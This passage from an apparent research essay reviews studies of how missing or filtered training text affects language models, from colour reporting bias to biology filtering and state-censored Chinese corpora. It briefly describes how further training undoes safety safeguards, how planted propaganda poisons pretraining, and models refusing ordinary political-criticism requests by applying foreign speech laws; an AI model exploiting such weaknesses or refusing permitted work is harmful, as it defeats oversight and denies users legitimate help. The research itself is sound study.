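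Small language models seemed to make this kind of mistake. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with text and with models' predictions. In a large collection of books, "green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana", presumably because nobody needs to say that a banana is yellow. The models' predictions were closer to the text than to people's ratings. For objects with one typical colour, the best text-only model chose that colour 42.9% of the time, about the same as picking the colour that most often appeared before the object's name in the books (43.9%).

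Much larger models did far better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to models with up to 540 billion parameters. After five worked examples, OpenAI's largest GPT-3 named the right colour for 82.3% of single-colour objects, and Google's largest PaLM did so for 80.8%. The smallest GPT-3 scored about 20%.

The larger models may not have learned to correct for what people leave out. The book counts include only colours directly before an object, so they miss sentences like "bananas turn yellow as they ripen". Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may use such longer passages, or may learn what "most" implies in a question about most bananas. Either way, the missing information was probably elsewhere in the corpus.

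Scale helped much less in a newer study of models that combine images and text. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examined four things people tend to leave out of captions: where objects are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after. In LAION, a collection of about two billion web captions, an estimated 0.1% described positions and 0.1% mentioned something absent, while the word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

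The team tested 32 OpenCLIP models that varied in size and amount of training data. Greater scale improved counting, which was the most common of the four skills in the captions. It barely helped with negation and did not help with positions or time. The models did worse than chance on negation, apparently because they ignored the word "not". Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall.

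Rare captions may not be the whole cause, because OpenCLIP learns by matching images to captions, which might not require these skills. Several more advanced models scored above 90% on positions, but their training data are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether larger scale or better captions led to the high scores.

When Kamath and colleagues asked caption writers to mention absent things, the share who did so rose from 2% to 52%. Training an existing model on data with many more counting examples raised its counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7%. Captions written partly by GPT-4 had some of the same omissions as human ones, so a model can leave out obvious things without refusing.

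### When a prompt contains an incomplete record

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a finished model allows for missing information when it reads a document. One question was whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and the model was shown a list of titles without that phrase. The correct answer was no if the list was complete, but if it covered only the top search results or one part of the conference, the correct answer was that there was no way to tell.

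The researchers wrote 2,500 pairs of such questions, changing only the completeness of the record within each pair. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B answered "no" to 37.2% of the questions that had no certain answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 to 40.8% and Gemma-4-12B to 76.0%. They did worst when only the type of source implied that a record was incomplete. In 24.7% of those cases, Qwen correctly answered that it couldn't tell, compared with 13.1% for Haiku and none for Gemma.

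When the text stated how complete the record was, explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal, and all three models got at least 94.9% of the pairs right. When the text only implied it, none got more than 15.1%. These are small models, and stronger ones may do better. But a pretraining corpus does not come with a statement of what it leaves out, so it is closer to the version of the test where completeness is only implied.

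Marking gaps also helps models notice them. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models of the time were poor at noticing omitted text, especially when omissions were few, but did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. A refusal somewhere in a corpus would be a less helpful marker, because it may have no visible connection to the text that was never written.

### From grammar and colour to refused topics

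The grammar experiments probably overstate how well a model can fill in missing facts. Grammar is regular, so a model can work out "a beautiful five days" from thousands of related phrases. It might infer from general chemistry that a battery could catch fire, but not that a particular model of battery caught fire 50 times last year.

Refusals may also remove related text. Misra and Mahowald's first test removed one narrow pattern and kept related ones, whereas a model that refuses questions about firing circuits may also refuse questions about detonators and fuses. A successor would then lose both the direct evidence and the text that might have made up for it. A model that withholds only the final values, as GPT-5 did, would leave a successor more to learn from.

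Colour is a limited comparison for a different reason. People leave out the colour of bananas because everyone knows it, but it still comes up in recipes, children's books and descriptions of other yellow things. Facts that models refuse to discuss are often known to few people, so other text may contain little that a larger model could use to recover them.

The effect of a gap probably also depends on what material remains. A successor should underestimate the risk if only reassuring pages remain, but if the whole subject is missing, it should either lack the information or extrapolate from similar products. These predictions are based on how training works and on the small grammar experiments, and much larger models might behave differently. Experiments that remove whole subjects from the corpus test more directly whether a model then lacks the information.

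Researchers could test the ideal learner's other skill, allowing for withheld evidence, without using real refusals. They could invent a set of products and train a model on 20 texts about each, none of which mentions a fire. For half the products, they could add documents explaining that publishers reject nine in ten fire reports. Under the earlier assumptions, an ideal learner would give fires a probability of 45% for those products and 11% for the others. If the model gave similar answers for both halves, it would be treating silence as evidence without allowing for the reason behind it. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

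## What happens when a topic is deliberately removed from training text?

Experiments that filter a topic out of the corpus before pretraining are the closest thing to a controlled test of how a gap in training text affects a model. They are more extreme than refusals, because a filter removes old pages as well as new ones. If filtering barely changed what a model knew, refusals would be unlikely to matter. A large effect would be harder to interpret, because losing only some of the text could have a much smaller effect.

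### A model without dangerous biology

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final stage called annealing. The strictest filter deleted every document with two or more terms from the blocklist, which removed 8.42% of documents from the first stage and 9.36% from the second. A less strict version kept those that a classifier labeled harmless. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

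The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a harder version, they gave the model one option at a time and compared the probabilities it assigned. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

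| Filter in the first stage | Filter in annealing | Removed topic, multiple choice | Removed topic, harder version | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

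With the strictest filter, the model did no better than guessing on the harder version, but it kept about three fifths of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the multiple-choice version. Some of that remaining lead may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. The general score, an average of four tests of school subjects, common sense and reading, fell by half a point with the strictest filter and rose with the others, so there is no sign that filtering consistently lowers it.

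Using the classifier to save harmless documents from removal restored little of the missing knowledge. This fits the earlier expectation that related text helps less with particular facts than with grammar.

The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. The team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. With the abstract in the prompt, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Models trained with "circuit breaking", a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's processing of an unwanted subject, struggled even with the answer in the prompt. The test suggested earlier for the firing-circuit example, pasting in a data sheet, can therefore distinguish missing information from at least one kind of trained suppression.

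The team also tried filling the gap with false text by having Claude rewrite papers on the removed topic, with either subtle or glaring errors, and adding them to the annealing text. The false papers did not lower the models' scores any further and often raised them. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough biology from the papers to exploit weaknesses in the tests, and that the errors were too inconsistent to create a coherent false belief. If so, scattered fabrications by chatbots might mislead a successor model less than one false account repeated on many pages.

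### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Refusals would leave many traces of a subject in the corpus, so it matters how much a model can learn from them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared two ways of removing medical content from training text while keeping biology. One deleted whole documents about medicine. The other hid individual medical words and phrases wherever they appeared, so an article about farming might lose only a remark about salmonella.

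Researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. At the largest size, a model trained with whole medical documents removed did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computation. A model trained with medical words hidden did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. Much of the difference is presumably because hiding words also removed medical phrases from documents that were mainly about something else.

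The contrast was much smaller on exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, whichever method the researchers used. Passing mentions may teach a model to recognise and predict medical language without teaching it enough to answer a clinical question.

Rathi and Radford also cite GPT-2 as an accidental example. OpenAI trained it on English pages, some of which contained a few words of French, and users could still get basic French out of it. A successor would probably also learn something about a refused subject from passing mentions, so these filtering experiments likely overstate the effect refusals would have.

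The deficit grew with model size because extra computation helped the unfiltered models more, as they had medical text to learn from. This doesn't imply that large filtered models were worse at medicine than small ones. Models of up to 1.8 billion parameters showed no sign of getting better at filling in what was missing, though larger ones might.

A model may learn little about a missing subject from related ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an experiment with 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. One was trained without biology articles, and another also without articles on medicine, chemistry, the Earth and the environment. The researchers then trained each model on biology to see how quickly it would recover. The first took 325 steps and the second 350, so removing the related subjects slowed recovery by only about 8%. Speed of recovery is an indirect measure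 of what a model knew beforehand, and these models were very small.

Removing a topic can also weaken a model on related subjects. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training text of a model with about one billion parameters. Its prediction penalty on correct exam answers was higher than an unfiltered model's by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. The increase for biology was about a third of that for medicine, even though the filter did not target biology.

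### How much later text fills the gap?

Glarou and Jaggi then trained the filtered model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until it predicted new papers as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 0.10 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel and about 0.0005% of its pretraining text. Hiding individual medical words raised the requirement to 0.23 million. DETER, the paper's own method, uses the document filter and also regularly trains the model to get worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. That raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

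EleutherAI's filtered models seemed far harder to teach the removed topic. They still resisted learning it after training on 305 million tokens of papers about it, about 3,000 times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model had needed. Those papers included the ones on which the test questions were based.

The two experiments probably differ most in what they measured, though they also differ in subject and model size. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which appear throughout, but to answer a question about one virus it needs a fact that may appear in only a few papers. If a developer adds only a little text to fill a gap, the successor could therefore sound fluent on the subject before it can answer questions about it reliably.

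### Does a filtered model know that it doesn't know?

Models trained on filtered text do not reliably admit ignorance. Rathi and Radford turned their largest models into chatbots and asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers, and hiding medical words during training cut correctness at least tenfold. Some answers were irrelevant, and others repeated one word over and over. A few were fluent but false, such as one that listed cancer among the possible causes of dry lips.

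The filtered models contained a usable signal that medical text was unfamiliar, though they apparently lacked detailed knowledge of medicine. A simple classifier that read their internal activity could tell medical words from other words almost as well as it could in an unfiltered model, but it was much less able to tell neurology from infectious disease.

Training can turn that signal into behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the chatbots (trained them further) on a small set of examples to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical words hidden then refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

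Rathi and Radford think the task was easy for the first model because it only had to separate words it had trained on from words it had not. A successor would lack that clear boundary if its corpus had less text on a refused subject rather than none. It would know all the subject's vocabulary and, much like the model trained with whole documents removed, might have no internal sign that its knowledge was patchy.

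No one appears to have measured how often filtered models give confident wrong answers about the subject removed from their training text. Rathi and Radford graded correctness but not confidence. EleutherAI's tests had no option for "I don't know", so a confident wrong answer scored the same as a wrong guess.

### Why missing facts can lead to invented ones

There is a theoretical reason to expect such errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out if it has not seen them. They assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. Pretraining tends to produce roughly calibrated models.

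Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about famous people who each come up several times, and 200 are about people who each come up once. The share of one-off facts, 20%, estimates the chance that the next birthday someone writes about will be missing from the corpus. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up yet. A calibrated model would therefore write about unfamiliar birthdays about 20% of the time. It would have to guess the dates, and nearly all of them would be false, since each guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

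Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Let *s* be the share of one-off facts, *E* the number of possible wrong answers to each question, *N* the number of training examples and δ the model's miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

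With only 1,000 examples, the third term is larger than 1, so the formula gives no useful lower bound on the error rate. With 100 million examples, *s* = 0.2, *E* = 364 and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18%.

Reducing the number of texts about a subject could raise this rate, because some facts that appeared several times would then appear only once. If 1,000 facts each appeared in three texts, and refusals prevented a random half of those texts from being written, about 375 of the facts would appear once and about 125 would not appear at all.

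The theory is less helpful when text is removed because of its content, because it assumes that the corpus is a random sample of what people write. Suppose a filter deletes all 200 birthdays that appear only once and keeps the rest. The estimate of missing facts falls from 20% to zero, although people will still ask about those birthdays. A model trained on that corpus would seldom bring them up, so the problem would appear only when a user asked. Kalai and colleagues treat questions that differ from the training text as a separate cause of errors, which their formula does not measure.

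Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the way developers grade models discourages it. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They suggest stating a confidence threshold in each question. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 90% sure.

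Calibration may be worth giving up. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately making a model overconfident about facts it had learned well reduced hallucination. This should help with facts that appear only once in the training text, but it doesn't supply facts that are missing from it.

### Can a model work out what was removed?

Even a thorough filter may leave hints from which a model could reconstruct the missing fact. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scattered clues. In one task, they called Paris "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 to predict its distance and direction from other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. They withheld its real name and country. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each.

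When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked which food people eat in the hidden city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the correct answer an average probability of 57%. No training example had mentioned food, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

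This ability was more limited on other tasks. Models trained on inputs and outputs could write a definition for most simple functions, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. When each set of examples came from one of two unnamed functions, they identified the pair better than chance but did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks both attempted. The researchers still thought that models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, because doing so would require much more complex reasoning.

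The city task is also easier than recovering a fact that a filter has removed. The models had already been trained on text about Paris, including its location and food, and only had to learn that the code name referred to it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Connecting the Dots* similarly called the results unsurprising because training can attach a new label to any concept a model can already represent. A model trained on no text about a particular virus has no such concept. The 5,000 clues for each city were also far more regular than any clues a filter would leave by accident.

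Later results are mixed. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three imaginary chatbots. "Pangolin" always replied in German, "Albatross" always gave the wrong yes-or-no answer, and "Axolotl" used words beginning with vowels. They then showed GPT-4o sample replies and asked for its name. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin but struggled with the other two, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give Axolotl's name.

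Models seem better at picking up a general tendency from scattered examples than at inferring missing facts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained to make risky choices later called themselves risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another, in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began behaving as if it lived in the nineteenth century. A successor might therefore infer an attitude towards a refused subject more easily than the missing facts. The low scores of EleutherAI's filtered models suggest that they learned little about the removed facts from related documents, though those models were much smaller than GPT-4 probably is.

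### The dispute over deliberate gaps

The case for filtering is strongest for models whose weights the developer releases. Anyone can retrain such a model, and the developer cannot recall it. According to EleutherAI, further training can undo most safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps, whereas its filtered models resisted 10,000 steps. Filtering also added less than 1% to the compute needed for training. An attacker could still train for longer, but would need good text on the subject, which could be expensive to assemble.

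Filtering offers little protection if the model can search the web, since it can use dangerous information it finds there. EleutherAI suggests that companies that keep their models' weights private might benefit from this, because they could train on filtered text and let only trusted users connect the model to a database of sensitive research.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Two research groups that removed toxic or harmful text found that their safety-trained models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. EleutherAI proposes a narrower version of this idea, in which filtering can remove precise scientific facts, because they come from a small share of documents, but can't prevent rudeness or attempts to help with a crime,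 because these need no specialist knowledge. If this is right, the biology results are a poor guide to whether gaps would change a successor's willingness to discuss a subject.

Ball and Hackemann object that censors can use the same tools, such as keyword lists to remove a historical event or classifiers to remove a viewpoint. They note that only an organisation able to pretrain a model can do this, but that it affects the model more deeply than post-training does. They count filtering as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors against users' interests. Their examples include reports that Chinese companies filter politically sensitive text out of their training data.

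They also warn that someone who filters or manipulates public data can shape other developers' models without those developers knowing. This applies less to a company that filters its own copy of the web, because everyone else can still use the original pages. It would apply to a filtered dataset that many developers download, although they could choose not to use it. It would also apply to refusals, which affect what people publish, because developers cannot easily recover pages that were never written.

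Ball and Hackemann call for competition between models, better auditing and public education, not for researchers to stop this work. Competition would help only if developers left different things out, and auditing requires information that developers rarely give. EleutherAI found that several large developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what or how much they removed. EleutherAI released its own models and code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. Outsiders therefore can't fully check what its filter caught, but publishing those documents would give an attacker the text needed to refill the gap. A developer could avoid this trade-off by letting an independent auditor inspect the removed text in private.

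## What do models learn from politically censored text?

State censorship is a long-running natural case of text that is missing because of its content (missing not at random). Nobody has a full list of what censors have removed. Governments that censor also publish a great deal of official text, so the behavior of a model trained on text from these countries may reflect the missing criticism, the added praise, or both.

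### Two Chinese encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) looked for the effects of censorship in language software. It compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since May 2015, with Baidu Baike, a mainland site that had about 16 times as many entries. Baidu reviews every edit before publication, and entries on national leaders and other sensitive subjects may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the June 1989 protest movement, the site returned an error.

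They studied word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case) and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. Other researchers had already trained one set of embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. To find out whether a word *t*, such as "election", had good or bad associations, Yang and Roberts compared it with a set of positive words, *A*, and a set of negative words, *B*:

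*s*(*t*, *A*, *B*) = average of cos(*t*, *p*) for *p* in *A* − average of cos(*t*, *q*) for *q* in *B*

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a higher *s* means more favourable associations. They used two collections of positive and negative words. One reflected party propaganda, with stability and prosperity as positive themes and chaos and decline as negative ones. The other came from a general dictionary of evaluative words. The table shows the difference between the encyclopedias, in standard deviations, for eight of their ten subjects. A negative number means the associations were less favourable in Baidu Baike.

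| Subject | Propaganda themes | General evaluative words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Chinese Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The differences are clearest for the party and the people it praises. Results for freedom and collective action depend on the choice of words, because Baidu Baike associated them with chaos but not with bad things in general.

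The last row is the most relevant to missing text. Baidu Baike associated dissidents with chaos and decline, but on the general measure their associations were no worse than in Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people to give their names strong associations. Two thirds of the 18 dissidents they studied had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia, even though it is much smaller. Scarcity may therefore have made the associations weak rather than hostile. The method cannot measure complete absence because it compares only words that appear in both sets of embeddings, and six of the chosen words did not.

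To test whether the differences would affect a practical program, the researchers then trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative. They used the same labelled headlines but different embeddings, and tested the classifiers on about 12,600 headlines containing the political words. The versions using Baidu Baike embeddings tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively than the Wikipedia versions did, and headlines about people the party praises more positively. One Baidu version labelled as negative a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. Overall accuracy did not reveal this slant because it hardly differed between the two sources. With the best type of classifier, it was 82.8% for Baidu Baike and 81.6% for Wikipedia.

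The most accurate type of classifier had about a third as much slant on freedom as the simplest type. Yang and Roberts also say they cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because the two encyclopedias have different editors, who know different things and choose different subjects.

### Official text in a modern corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for official text in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to government scripts and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for long passages with the same wording.

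About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion, matched text from the official articles, around 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the official articles. Only 12% came from a known government or news site, so blocking official websites would miss most of this text.

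To see what such text does to a model, the team took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched by broad topic, year and length;
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that closely resembled the official articles.

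The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every copy the same brief training in following instructions. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction training. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

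The other two collections also shifted the answers in the government's favour, but by less. The model trained on ordinary web pages still called China an autocracy, but it described local elections as fair and China's electoral system as multi-party. The original model had called the elections fair only "to a certain extent".

The same articles would probably affect a commercial model less than they affected the model in the experiment. The scripted articles were the last Chinese text the model was trained on before instruction training, and recent text tends to influence models more. Llama 2's training also included little other Chinese text to balance them. The effect was smaller when the team translated the instruction examples into Chinese, but the main results held when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

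### What commercial models say in different languages

Models built in China are weak evidence of how a censored corpus affects a model. Pan and Xu found that they refuse far more political questions than models built elsewhere, and Waight and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o did on 99% of questions. But *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, points out that such behaviour could come from the corpus, later training or a filter on the finished answers. Western developers have no legal duty to follow Chinese censorship rules in their own markets, so their models provide a cleaner test of the corpus's effect.

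Waight and colleagues asked Western models the same questions about China in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that judges could not tell the original language. Nine research assistants picked GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as the more favourable one 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With a language model as judge, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi or the party.

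If state control of the media causes this difference, other countries should show it too. The team tested this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the country, its institutions and its leaders than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or the local-language ones were slightly less favourable. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern in a later test of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

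The result for free countries counts against the idea that people everywhere simply write more warmly about their own country in their own language, but it does not rule out other causes. Only six of the 37 countries were in the lowest category of press freedom, and countries with a controlled press may differ from the rest in wealth, in how much they publish online and in what their people believe.

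Comparing Chinese with English also mixes the effects of censorship with those of every other difference between the two languages. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, reduced this problem by comparing Simplified characters, used mostly in mainland China, with Traditional characters, used mostly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The same question can be written in either script without changing its grammar or meaning, but the model receives different characters.

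Researchers asked seven Western models to describe 1,147 people and subjects that are sensitive in China, along with 491 ordinary nouns as a control. For example, ChatGPT's Simplified Chinese answer about the Uyghurs described their festivals and farming and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. Its Traditional Chinese answer described mass detention, surveillance and genocide.

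Leaving refusals aside, Ahmed and colleagues measured how opinionated the answers were, how much they resembled Baidu Baike rather than Wikipedia, and how strongly their wording associated each subject with good or bad adjectives. Across seven models and three measures, 11 of 21 comparisons suggested censorship when the questions were in Chinese. In five of those 11, the same model also showed a significant difference on the ordinary nouns, which censorship should not affect. The other six, which involve five of the models, are still evidence of an effect, but weaker evidence than the total of 11 suggests.

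The models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified ones (7,850 times), and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for most of the difference. If the models had learned to stay silent from censored text, we would expect more refusals in Simplified characters. Sexual subjects produced the most refusals, so many refusals probably reflect ordinary safety training.

Text about censorship can also affect a model, even if nothing is missing from its corpus. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports figures from Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten models for political criticism such as protest flyers. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. In nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning mentioned laws against such criticism, although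 the testers were in Australia. The model had evidently learned about those laws and applied them to requests from a country where they had no force.

### Missing criticism or added praise?

None of these studies separates the effect of removing criticism from the effect of adding official text, and both can change the balance of a corpus in the same way. Suppose that without censorship there would be 100 critical and 100 favourable pages about a protest. If censors delete half of the critical pages, 100 of the remaining 150 are favourable. If they delete nothing but publish 100 favourable pages of their own, 200 of the 300 are favourable. The share is two thirds in both cases, so a model asked for its opinion of the protest might give the same answer.

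The difference should be easier to see in the facts the model learns. If censors delete half of the critical pages at random, a detail that appeared on only one of them has an even chance of being lost. If they only add pages, every detail remains but makes up a smaller part of the corpus.

An experiment could separate the two effects by training identical models from scratch on four versions of a corpus:

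| | Critical pages kept | Critical pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| No official pages added | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Official pages added | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Researchers would add unrelated text to make the versions equal in length. Comparing versions 1 and 2 would show the effect of removal alone, and comparing versions 1 and 3 would show the effect of official text alone. In the protest example, version 4 would contain 50 critical and 200 favourable pages, so 80% would be favourable. If the model trained on version 4 favoured the government more than expected from that mix, official text would be more persuasive when little criticism remained to contradict it. The researchers would need to ask the models for opinions and for details that appeared only on the critical pages.

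No published study appears to have done this. Yang and Roberts effectively compared version 4 with version 1, but their two encyclopedias also differ in other ways. Waight and colleagues added official text but never deleted criticism. Their ordinary web pages come closest to version 2, because the team had removed text resembling the official articles, but any criticism censored earlier would still be missing. Those pages still made the model more favourable to the government, as one would expect if they lacked criticism.

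But there are other explanations. The team removed only pages that resembled its two collections of official articles, so other state media probably remained. The pages may also express sincere support for the government. It is less likely that learning more Chinese made answers more positive in general, because answers about other countries changed much less. To test whether missing criticism caused the change, researchers would need a similar collection of Chinese pages with the criticism still in it.

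Experiments on other subjects offer a rough guide. EleutherAI's filtering removed text without replacing it, and the main effect was to reduce the model's knowledge. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that planted text shifted base models of every size tested, although the effect after further training was weaker in larger models. These results suggest that removing text mostly affects a model's knowledge, while adding text affects the position its answers express. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments used different subjects and measured different things.

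China's blocks on Wikipedia might provide a natural experiment in how removing text affects models. According to research that Yang and Roberts cite, a block in 2005 led people outside mainland China to also contribute less, because they had lost part of their audience. Wikipedia lost potential text, and no official articles replaced it. Because Wikipedia keeps dated versions of its pages, researchers could train models on versions from before and after the block, though they would have to account for everything else that changed.

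This distinction affects how much we can infer about refusals from the Chinese evidence. The experiment with scripted news is a poor comparison because when a writer gives up after a refusal, text disappears and nothing official replaces it. The experiment is more relevant to models that replace the facts with a government's account, as later versions of Qwen increasingly did with sensitive images.

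### What other languages can supply

A gap in one language's training text need not keep a model from learning the missing information. ChatGPT described the detention of Uyghurs in Traditional Chinese characters but omitted it from its answer in Simplified characters, so the information was available to it. The question's language and script seem to influence which parts of the training text a model draws on. Testers should therefore question a successor model in several languages before concluding that it lacks the information.

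Ahmed and colleagues tried something similar by asking questions in English and requesting answers in Chinese. This reduced the signs of censorship in most models, particularly the resemblance to Baidu Baike, but did not remove them. One measure got worse, with six of the seven models significantly less opinionated in Simplified than in Traditional characters, up from four when the questions were in Chinese. The language of the answer apparently matters as well as the language of the question.

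Slant can also pass between languages. In the Llama 2 experiment, scripted news in Simplified Chinese also made answers in Traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean more favourable to China's government. Traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean share progressively fewer characters with Simplified Chinese. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones. Traditional Chinese is therefore both a likely source of the missing criticism and the language most open to influence from the official text.

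*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Western models did worse on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese than in English, and attributed this partly to Chinese censorship. But the paper also noted that mainland China has about 60 times Taiwan's population. Mainland views would probably dominate Chinese web text even without censorship.

Some evidence suggests that text in other languages does not fully make up for a shortage in the local one. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of GPT-4 to answer 94 questions from the World Values Survey as a citizen of a given country would, in the local language. Across 21 pairs of countries and languages, the amount of online text in the language accounted for 72% of the variation in accuracy for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for the newer GPT-4o. GPT-4o's error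 rate was more than five times as high in the languages with the least text as in those with the most.

These figures are correlations, and languages with little online text are often spoken in countries whose values differ most from those in English-language sources. China's version of the survey lacked 18 questions, including some about elections and civil war, and the researchers left Mandarin out of their main results.

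*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses opposing views, such as LGBT rights, to keep a single official viewpoint from dominating the training text. If the filter also removes Russian-language dissent that survived censorship, the model will have to learn what dissenters think from other languages.

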